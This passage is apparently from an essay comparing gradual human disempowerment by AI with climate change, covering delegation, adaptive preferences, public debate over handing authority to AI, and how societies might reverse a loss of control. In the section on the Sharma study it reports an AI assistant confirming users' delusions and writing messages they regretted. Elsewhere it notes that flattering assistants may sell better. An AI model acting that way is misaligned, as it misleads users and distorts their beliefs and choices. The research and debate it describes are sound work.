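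Sudden or clear-cut changes are easier to notice. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* uses 1,605 survey responses about 2022. People who had lived through more record-breaking days were more likely to think the year was unusually hot, but no more likely to believe in climate change. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) reports experiments in which some participants saw a town's winter temperatures and others saw whether its lake had frozen each year. The two records showed equivalent trends, but people who saw the lake record rated the effect of climate change on the town 0.4 standard deviations higher.

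Somebody could report human influence in the same way, for example by publishing each year whether a town's own staff could still draw up its budget. That might keep people from getting used to a slow decline. But the lake record worked partly by creating an "illusion" of a sudden shift, so such reports could also persuade people that a smooth decline had a threshold, as happened with 1.5°C.

Moore and colleagues measured how people felt separately from what people remarked on, which let them show that people had grown used to a harm. With AI, both measures might show nothing wrong. The citizens of a well-run automated state might notice no loss and feel happy, and someone would still have to decide whether their happiness made the loss acceptable.

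### What people approve of when they talk to an AI

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how far people's approval of AI can be trusted. *Who's in Charge?* studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. They could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could disempower someone. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe".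 Anthropic's summary of the research gives the rates for severe cases.

| What the AI may distort | Example of a severe case | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | A user relies on Claude to decide what is right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user hands Claude many decisions across different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

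Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

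Rates this low are hard to measure. The most common severe category contains about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the grading model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of the 1,140 would be false alarms. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human grader's, which is good agreement but doesn't rule out an error rate of one in 2,000. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

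To find out whether users liked these conversations, the researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average.

The results changed when the transcript showed that the conversation had affected the user's beliefs or actions. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then regretted it because it didn't sound like them. Approval in cases like these was below average. But users who had adopted false beliefs approved more often than average, and most of them still held those beliefs. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of them.

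The low ratings partly result from the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by looking for regret. The high ratings are more informative, because people who still believe a falsehood have no reason to complain, unlike people who regret sending a message and know that something went wrong. Approval is therefore least reliable when part of the harm is that people don't know about it.

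The ratings have other weaknesses. Few users rate their conversations, and those who do may not be typical. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer. The researchers also studied each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether users who were pleased at the time later regretted it. Flagged conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may only reflect a change in who was giving ratings.

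AI companies use people's preferences to train their models, so an assistant could learn to win the approval that seems to justify relying on it. Sharma and colleagues tested for this with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like. They gave Claude 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked without the preference model.

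Sharma and colleagues do not regard deference alone as disempowerment. Children defer to parents, patients defer to doctors, and a sailor who buys a GPS receiver and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but no power that matters. They allow that the high ratings might reflect a robust human wish to defer. Their definition also leaves out the kind of influence that Kulveit and colleagues worry about. A citizen could have accurate beliefs, sincere values and actions that match them, and still live in a country where no human influences the government. The study is therefore better evidence about how much approval proves than about how much influence people have lost.

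### The town that keeps voting yes

Suppose a town lets an AI system set its annual budget. Residents vote every year on whether to continue, and about 80% vote yes. The roads improve, taxes fall a little, and the system does exactly what the town asked for. Have the residents lost anything?

Anyone who thinks that a change people endorse does not harm them will answer that the residents haven't been disempowered. The residents use their power every time they vote, and they have used it to get better roads. If they had given the job to a committee of accountants, few would call them disempowered. Insisting that they are worse off means telling adults that they don't understand their own interests. The 20% who vote no have lost only in the way that minorities lose any election.

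That answer takes the residents' preferences as given. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster asks where preferences come from. His title refers to the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they were sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, meaning that people without noticing stop wanting what they cannot have. He sees nothing suspect in the different case of someone who deliberately learns to want less, as a Stoic might.

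The town's approval vote might rise from 55% in the first year to 90% in the fifteenth. If approval is all that matters, the arrangement is more legitimate than ever. But if the finance staff have retired and nobody else knows how to draft a budget, Elster would have reason to trust the later vote less, because residents may be resigned rather than satisfied. Offering them a good alternative would help show which. If a neighbouring town offered to lend its budget office and approval fell to 50%, many residents had probably been making the best of what they had. If approval stayed at 90%, they probably just liked the system.

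In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable supply of clean water. They did not think of their situation as unhealthy until a government programme gave them something to compare it with. Nussbaum concludes that satisfaction is a poor guide to justice, and proposes a list of capabilities that every society should secure for its members, including the ability to take part in political choices.

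She wants governments to protect people's ability to do something, whether or not they choose to do it. A person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food, but only the first could eat. By that standard, residents who leave budgeting to software are like the person who fasts, as long as they could take back control of the budget.

A critic who argues this way can dismiss any approval as adaptive. The same argument applies to residents who were content with potholes before the AI arrived, who may have been content only because they had never seen a well-run budget. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns outsiders not to assume that people who accept bad conditions cannot think for themselves, since many are making sensible trade-offs among poor options. She treats a preference as suspect when it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing,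 when it formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and when the person would probably give it up after reflection and in better conditions. The town's vote doesn't obviously meet any of these criteria. A critic would have to show that self-government is part of basic flourishing, which is the point in dispute.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that the law should generally let people run their own lives, but should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. We respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, and this choice ends it. Mill writes that freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free". He does not object to every restriction that people accept, since ordinary life is full of them.

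By this argument the town's annual vote is harmless, because the residents keep the freedom to change their minds. A charter that gave the system permanent control of the budget would be wrong even if every resident signed it. In one way it would be worse than Mill's case, because it would bind residents not yet born, whereas the slave binds only himself. Mill's argument is less helpful for contracts of ten or thirty years, which are neither slavery nor a free choice renewed each year.

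Mill's second objection would trouble the town more. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagines a perfectly good despot of superhuman ability. He expected the people's minds to weaken under such a ruler, because they would never need to think about their common affairs. The same could happen to residents who vote yes every year and never look at a budget again. Defenders of the arrangement can reply that most residents never looked at a budget before, and that they may find better things to think about.

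Another argument is that losing power need not be a catastrophe, even when the people losing it object. Britain's aristocracy lost most of its political power as the country industrialised, and much of it fought the change. The House of Lords rejected the government's budget in 1909, and two years later it lost the power to block most laws. Few people now call this a catastrophe, because most aristocrats remained comfortable while millions of others gained votes and income. By this argument, people could lose power relative to AI systems and still live well, with property law protecting them as it protects retired people who live on their investments. If AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, their gains should count too.

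Suppose, as a rough illustration, that people own 90% of all wealth and AI systems, in a world that lets them own property, own the other 10%. If people's wealth grows by 3% a year and the AI systems' by 6%, then after a century people are 19 times as rich but own only 34% of the total. This is relative disempowerment without poverty. It would become absolute disempowerment if the AI systems bid up the price of land and energy so much that people could not afford enough of them despite their greater wealth.

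The comparison with aristocrats has weaknesses. The aristocrats lost their privileges to other human beings and kept the same vote as everyone else, so they went from an oversized share of power to an equal one, not to none. Retired people can rely on property law partly because the judges and police officers who enforce it are human beings who hope to retire themselves. The town's residents may well get the comfort that the aristocrats had. But people approve of the aristocracy's decline in large part because excluded groups gained a say, and no excluded group gains one when software takes over the budget.

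### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began quarrelling publicly over this question in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI once doing so is safe. They reason that if AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so is irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare handing over authority to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer.

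Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei also said people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

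Amodei replied the same day. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026, Newsweek), he called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will to AI, and said that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He thought Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026).

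The distinction between governing and finishing a task is useful for cancer drugs but much less useful for the town. Drafting a budget is a task that can be finished, but it also decides whose street gets repaired and who pays. If the residents approve the budget each year without reading it, the system governs them in practice, through the kind of democratic process that Amodei wants to protect.

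Many people in the industry seem to expect a handover to AI without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation a "silent consensus" and urges people to reject it. He told an audience at Harvard that people share this view because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI but could see no other option. Unlike Elster's fox, who persuaded himself that the grapes were sour, the employee accepted the outcome without coming to like it, so his acceptance should not be counted as endorsement.

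Others do argue for a handover. As Teslo reads him, the essayist Scott Alexander would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo objects that nobody has explained how most of humanity would consent to this, or how anyone could be sure that the AI was benevolent. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman co-wrote, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that most AI companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan, and that the only alternative at least as good is not to build superintelligent AI at all.

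Polls have not settled what the public thinks about handing control to AI. Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, and a November USC Annenberg survey that found broad support for more oversight of AI. A person could hold both views and still willingly let software run the town budget. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism*, calls handover extremely unpopular with the general public and cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports it. If both claims are right, some of the people closest to the decision are much more willing to hand over control than the public they would be deciding for.

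To get useful results, pollsters would have to ask about particular powers, since people would respond very differently to "surrendering free will" and "letting AI dispatch ambulances". They would also have to ask more than once. People may oppose a change beforehand and approve of it afterwards, either because it turned out well or because they got used to it.

### When some players see nothing to lose

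Disagreement about whether disempowerment is a harm makes cooperation harder even if everyone agrees on the facts. In Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold game, missing the threshold costs each player €15. Suppose players think it would cost them half as much, perhaps because they see an even chance that the change would be no loss. The widest range of uncertainty at which selfish players still cooperate then falls from 15.8 chips to 7.9 (7.5 ÷ 0.95). If the threshold is somewhere between 145 and 155 chips, a €1 chip is worth €0.80 to its buyer instead of €1.55, so players stop buying. To restore cooperation, researchers would have to narrow that range from 10 chips to less than 7.9.

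It may be more realistic to assume that some players fear the full loss and others see no loss at all. Each player can buy at most 20 chips. If three of the ten see nothing to lose and buy none, the other seven can buy only 140 between them, which is below even the lowest possible threshold. The seven then cannot protect themselves, however much they are willing to pay.

Climate negotiators face this problem too, because people who deny that warming is dangerous see little to lose. Events can prove those people wrong, but someone who would welcome being governed by AI may not be making a factual mistake, so better science might never resolve the disagreement.

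### Tests for endorsement

People who disagree about whether a transfer of power is good may still agree on what makes consent to it genuine. The evidence and arguments about the town suggest three tests. First, people should know what they are approving, because Claude's users gave high ratings to conversations that had misled them. Second, they should be able to withdraw their approval, as Mill's argument requires. Third, they should approve while they still have a real alternative, because otherwise nobody can tell approval from resignation.

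| Test | The town passes if | The town fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Residents who study the budget closely approve about as often as everyone else | Approval drops sharply among those who learn what the budget does |
| Revocable | A "no" vote returns the budget to people within a year | The contract is permanent, or too costly to end |
| Made while alternatives exist | The ballot includes a workable budget that human staff have prepared | The only alternative is to have no budget |

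The town could check the first test by choosing 100 residents at random, giving them a week with independent accountants, and asking them to vote. The political scientist James Fishkin has run similar exercises, called deliberative polls, on many subjects. The margin of error for 100 people is about 10 points, so if 80% of the town approves but only 55% of the panel does, the gap is far too large to be chance. A panel result of 75% would be within the margin and so wouldn't be evidence of a problem. The accountants must not rely on the system they are checking, because the panel might then only become more confident in a mistaken view.

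The third test costs money every year, because somebody has to prepare a budget that the town will probably reject. That expense is necessary to know what the vote means, and it is similar to the expense of keeping trained caseworkers in a welfare office that could manage without them.

With these tests, lawmakers can set a limit without specifying how much influence people may give up. A law could instead forbid any public body to hand a power to software unless the people subject to that power had approved the handover within the past five years in a vote that met all three conditions. People could support that law whether they like the town's arrangement or dread it. The law might also raise the perceived loss in the threshold game, since people who disagree about AI government in general may still agree that being tricked or trapped into it would be bad. So for decisions like the town's,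 the difference that endorsement creates between AI and climate is manageable.

The tests work much less well where nobody holds a vote. Most delegation to AI happens when a company buys software or a person signs up for a service, and each of them can be informed, be free to leave and have plenty of alternatives. Everyone's choice could pass all three tests and everyone could still dislike the combined effect. For example, a million people might each gain $100 from using a service, while their combined use costs each of them $200. A government could hold a referendum on the combined effect, but voters would need to know how much influence they had lost overall, and nobody can measure that yet.

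The tests would not settle some disagreements, only shift them to questions such as how much information is enough or how good the alternative budget has to be. Someone who agrees with Mill about the good despot would reject the town's arrangement even if it passed every test, and someone who cares only about people's welfare might accept a permanent charter that failed two of them. Revocability is also easy to confirm on paper but hard in practice, because a town can keep its right to vote against the arrangement long after it has lost the people who could act on the result.

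## Could people still turn back after crossing the line?

Disempowerment would damage people's means of responding to it. For example, a town that votes to take back its budget from AI needs people who can still draw one up. Kulveit and colleagues warn that disempowerment may undermine the usual ways in which societies correct their course, and cause harms that people can't recognise in advance. Climate policy seldom has this problem. If Greenland's ice sheet passes its threshold, the sea will rise for centuries, but engineers can still build sea walls and voters can still replace a government that refuses to pay for them.

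Corrective capacity is a society's ability to notice that it has gone wrong and reverse course. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control in similar terms, as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. People could lose the ability to set goals as well as to reach them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* scores how much influence people have now separately from whether they have lost it for good. A low score for present influence would not show that a society had passed a point of no return. Norwegians had very little say over their government under German occupation in 1942, but they held free elections in 1945.

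A government that overshoots a temperature goal can plan to return to it later by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Planning to overshoot a limit on disempowerment would be much riskier, because the people who had to reverse the loss would have less power to do it. The limit would have to be set before the point of no return, which people might pass while life still seemed comfortable.

### Climate damage weakens governments too

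The contrast with climate is only partial, because climate damage could also make it harder for people to turn back. Laybourn, Evans and Dyke argue in *Derailment risk* (2023) that it could use up the money, labour and attention that societies need to deal with its causes. For example, heat makes workers less productive, and failed harvests can lead governments to hoard food instead of cooperating. But disasters might also increase support for climate action, and Laybourn and colleagues found too little research to say which effect is stronger.

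A later report on the same risk, which the University of Exeter helped produce, cites the 2024 floods around Valencia, which killed more than 200 people. Vox, a populist party that opposes climate action, blamed the disaster on "climate fanaticism" and gained support in the polls.

Storms provide a better test because nobody chooses when they strike. *Storm Autocracies* (Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu, 2022) finds that storms in island countries between 1950 and 2020 lowered a standard democracy score by about 4% in the following year. The likely reason, according to Deakin University's *Disaster aid helps fund rise of 'storm autocrats' in island nations*, is that disaster aid comes with few conditions, so politicians can use it to buy off citizens who have just become more vulnerable. Other researchers have found that democracy scores rise after disasters, so the direction of the effect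 is disputed.

*Climatic risks to adaptive capacity* (Serdeczny, Andrijevic and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that economies recover from climate disasters in about two years on average, but also studies in which the economic effects of cyclones last 15 to 20 years. Vulnerable countries also pay more to borrow, which leaves them less to spend on protection against the next storm.

Climate change can therefore damage people's ability to correct course, but it does so unevenly and as a side effect. A cyclone that cripples one island leaves other countries able to send help. In AI disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, the loss of that ability is the harm itself, and competition spreads it to every country.

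### When one repair creates another dependence

People might hope that if AI weakened their hold on the economy, they could use the state or culture to restore it. Kulveit and colleagues think this could fail because influence between the economy, culture and the state works equally well for good and bad purposes. A government can restrain a harmful industry, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. AI systems might find opportunities for such influence faster than lobbyists.

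Even a well-meant fix can move the problem elsewhere. The main example is redistribution. Suppose AI doubles a country's income but eliminates most wages, and the government raises taxes on profits to pay citizens an income. For simplicity, assume ordinary citizens own no companies.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 10 |
| Profits | 40 | 190 |
| Tax on wages, at 30% | 18 | 3 |
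| Tax on profits, at 30% before and 50% after | 12 | 95 |
| State payments to citizens | 0 | 70 |
| Citizens' income after tax | 42 | 77 |

Citizens are 83% better off, but by refusing to pay tax they could now deprive the state of only 3% of its revenue, compared with 60% before AI. The state could take away 91% of their income by stopping redistribution payments. Redistribution has protected people from poverty but made them depend on the goodwill of a state that needs their support less.

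Alaska has a small version of this arrangement. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

A government could reduce this dependence by giving every citizen shares in AI companies instead of a yearly payment. Confiscating shares is harder than cutting a payment, but citizens would still need courts and police willing to protect their property.

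Other repairs involve similar trade-offs. A state that protects people from harmful AI-made culture gains more control over what they hear, and giving voters more direct power over the state means a harmful shift in culture can affect government more quickly. Kulveit and colleagues show that such repairs can backfire, but that doesn't mean they always will. Western Europe's welfare states expanded in the twentieth century without ending democracy, although most recipients also worked and paid taxes at some point in their lives.

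### Do states treat people well because they need them?

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political rights had stronger economies and armies. He thinks states will lose that reason to treat people well once machines can do the work and the fighting.

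Duvenaud also expects governments to have more to lose by allowing freedom. A state can tolerate protests when most people have jobs. If 30 or 40% of the population had nothing but free time, he argues, constant disruption could bring the state down, so it would restrict protest. People living on a fixed pool of state payments would also have reason to resent one another's influence, since a larger share for one group would mean less for the rest. He concedes that he has no decisive argument that people would fail to keep a small share of the wealth indefinitely.

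The nearest evidence comes from oil-funded states. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviews hundreds of studies and concludes that oil helps dictatorships survive. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. The effect seems to have begun in the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. Until 1979, dictatorships with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies, but afterwards those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so.

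An experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia supports the proposed mechanism. Villagers monitored officials more closely when the researcher made taxation the issue, but a windfall had no such effect.

In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner think the pattern comes overwhelmingly from the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. When they correct for the survival of those small states, they find no general curse. Mexico and Indonesia became democracies despite being major oil producers, and oil money arguably helped sustain democracy in Venezuela for decades. They suggest oil may even have helped some new democracies last.

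Both sides could be partly right, since Mexico is where Ross's pattern stops. His evidence that oil helps dictatorships last is much stronger than his evidence that it makes democracies collapse. For AI, this gives some reason to fear that people who had lost power to a state that didn't need them would struggle to get it back, but little reason to think that a healthy democracy would take their power away in the first place. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so we can't learn from them what a state would do without them.

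### Would people let it happen?

The strongest objection is that people would fight back long before they became powerless. Jedlička describes several ways this could happen, such as forecasts of disempowerment alarming people enough that they prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for when society responds to an expected AI breakthrough strongly enough to redirect the technology, possibly before the breakthrough happens.

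Workers have resisted machines before. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also cites psychological research showing that people who feel they are losing a freedom become motivated to restore it. He doubts that AI would spread the same way everywhere, because Europe, China and the United States have such different institutions.

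He doesn't claim that resistance must succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and people who grow attached to AI companions may defend the technology. His paper widens the range of plausible futures but doesn't estimate how likely each is.

Whether resistance works depends on how much leverage people still have when they begin to resist. The writers could stop work because studios needed scripts. A simple model shows why this matters. Let L be the share of their influence that people have lost, from 0 to 1. Suppose that their motive to resist grows with the loss (L) while their leverage shrinks with it (1 − L), and that competition pushes them out with a constant pressure p:

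dL/dt = p − L(1 − L)

Resistance is weak at first, because few people have lost anything. It peaks at 0.25, when half of all influence is lost, and then weakens because people have less influence to resist with. If the pressure is 0.16, the loss grows to 0.2 and stops, because resistance now matches the pressure. Jedlička would be right about such a society. If the pressure is above 0.25, resistance never matches it, and the loss continues until people have no influence left.

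Turning back is harder than stopping in time. Suppose the pressure stays at 0.3 until people have lost 90% of their influence, and a government then reduces it to 0.16. That would have been low enough to stop the loss at 20%, but resistance is now only 0.09, so the loss continues. People would regain influence only if the pressure fell below 0.09. This is hysteresis, as in the ball that stays in its new valley after the push ends.

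If people anticipated further losses and resisted as if they had already lost twice as much, resistance would double at every stage and could withstand a pressure of up to 0.5. The model's formulas are guesses, and a real society might keep its leverage for much longer. But the model shows how either Jedlička or Kulveit and colleagues could be right, depending on how strong the pressure is and how early people respond.

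Other critics of the original argument think a gradual loss would be easier to correct than a sudden takeover, because people would understand the problem better as it developed and could use more capable AI to help solve it. These critics also doubt that everyone would lose power. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, the leaders of a few governments and companies would stay in charge, and a group that small could negotiate a halt.

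In that case those leaders could still reverse course, but everyone else would depend on whether they wanted to. The critics generally accept this danger and regard it as a concentration of power among humans, which they think is more likely than everyone being disempowered. Their hope that AI would help also depends on assistants telling people unwelcome truths, and companies may find that flattering assistants sell better.

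### How groups have regained power

People have recovered power that seemed lost. In Mississippi, about two-thirds of Black men of voting age were registered to vote soon after the American Civil War. Violence, a poll tax and a literacy test reduced this to about 6% by 1892. In 1964 about 7% of Black adults were registered, but by 1967, after the federal Voting Rights Act, about 60% were.

An observer in 1950 might easily have called that loss irreversible. Kopp and colleagues argue that people can judge irreversibility in societies only in hindsight. They also warn that talk of harmful social tipping points can create a mistaken sense of inevitability. If people believed that AI had already made them powerless, they might stop using the leverage they still had.

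Black Southerners had leverage of their own and help from outside. In Montgomery, Alabama, they made up about three-quarters of bus passengers, and they stayed off the buses for more than a year until a Supreme Court ruling ended segregated seating. Millions of others had moved to northern states where they could vote, which gave national politicians a reason to listen.

The Polish trade union Solidarity had about 10 million members when the government imposed martial law in 1981, and the government later banned it. Strikes in 1988 helped force negotiations, and the next year Solidarity won all but one of the parliamentary seats it was allowed to contest. By then the Soviet Union was no longer willing to send troops.

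In 1988, 56% of Chilean voters rejected another term for the dictator Augusto Pinochet. The head of the air force publicly admitted the defeat that night, and other military chiefs refused to give Pinochet emergency powers.

In each case the authorities depended on people who could refuse to cooperate, such as passengers, shipyard workers or generals. AI could remove much of that dependence. If it did so everywhere, no outside government would be left to help.

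Groups do not always need this kind of leverage, though. Māori, a small minority in New Zealand, used protests and legal arguments to win a tribunal in 1975, which now hears claims dating back to 1840. Later settlements returned some land and paid compensation. Māori succeeded largely by persuading other people. Persuasion might also work on AI systems designed to care about what people want, but people would then depend on that design. These examples are also successes, and many other groups never regained what they had lost.

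### How long would a reversal take?

The ice sheets of the last ice age took tens of thousands of years to grow. If Greenland's ice melted, no vote or treaty could bring it back on a timescale that matters to governments. Institutions can change much faster. Jedlička uses railway gauges to show how a choice can become hard to undo. But the United States, which once had more than twenty incompatible gauges, changed many of its tracks quickly. In 1886, railway workers across the South moved one rail on about 11,500 miles of track in roughly two days, because the companies had agreed on a date.

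A society that still had the necessary skills and agreed to take back control might do so quickly. Rebuilding lost skills takes longer. Suppose a government agency with 1,000 experienced staff stops hiring, and 25 retire each year. If it later decides to rebuild, and each experienced person can train one newcomer every two years, the number of trained staff doubles in that time.

| Years since hiring stopped | Experienced staff left | Years needed to get back to 1,000 |
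|---|---|---|
| 10 | 750 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 500 | 2 |
| 30 | 250 | 4 |
| 38 | 50 | 8.6 |
| 40 | 0 | No one left to teach |

The agency loses staff steadily, but eventually it can no longer rebuild. In practice, it could hire experts from abroad or learn from old manuals, unless other countries had automated the same work.

A policy could limit the time needed to rebuild. A law might require the agency always to be able to return to full human staffing within two years, so in this example it would have to start hiring again by year 20. Such a limit has a clear unit, unlike most measures of human influence. But it covers only whether people could do the work, and the agency would also need permission to give the work back to them.

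### Rehearsing a reversal

A lost ability can go unnoticed until somebody needs it. Silicon Valley Bank had been paying ordinary withdrawals without trouble before customers tried to withdraw $42 billion on 9 March 2023. Regulators closed it the next day. Similarly, a ministry's right to switch off its software may look secure for years because nobody tries to exercise that right.

Ireland's health service had to operate without its computers in May 2021, when it shut down all its IT systems because of a criminal cyberattack. Hospitals kept working with pen and paper but cancelled many appointments, and full recovery took about four months. A government could learn about such weaknesses more safely by rehearsing a shutdown.

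One drill would be to run a service without AI for a day. Suppose a welfare agency normally decides 10,000 claims a day. If its staff manage 6,000 without the software in the first year's drill and 4,000 in the next, the agency has become more dependent on it. The drill would also give staff some practice, which would help preserve the skill it measures. An outside inspector could choose the date to stop managers from bringing in extra people. Where errors are dangerous, as in medicine, the drill could use old cases with known outcomes.

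A harder drill would be to revoke a delegation for several months. This would test whether the contract allows this, whether the supplier hands over the records, whether officials can make the decisions the software used to make, and whether a town's right to withdraw its approval works in practice.

A slow reversal is evidence that people have lost influence only if they could have acted faster before the AI software arrived, so results need a baseline from that time. Even today, a majority of citizens can't quickly get a particular data centre shut down, because its owner has legal rights.

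A country might be unable to turn back even if each of its agencies had passed its own drill. Suppose ten agencies each need 500 reserve workers to run without AI, and all plan to call on the same pool of 1,000. Each agency could pass a drill on its own, but only two could switch off their AI at once. The government would need to run drills with several agencies at a time, which would be expensive and would disrupt services people rely on.

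Drills also take place with the government's permission, so they can't show what would happen if citizens wanted to take back a power that the government, or a company it depended on, was determined to keep. A police force might pass every test of its ability to work without AI and still use AI against people who demanded a reversal.
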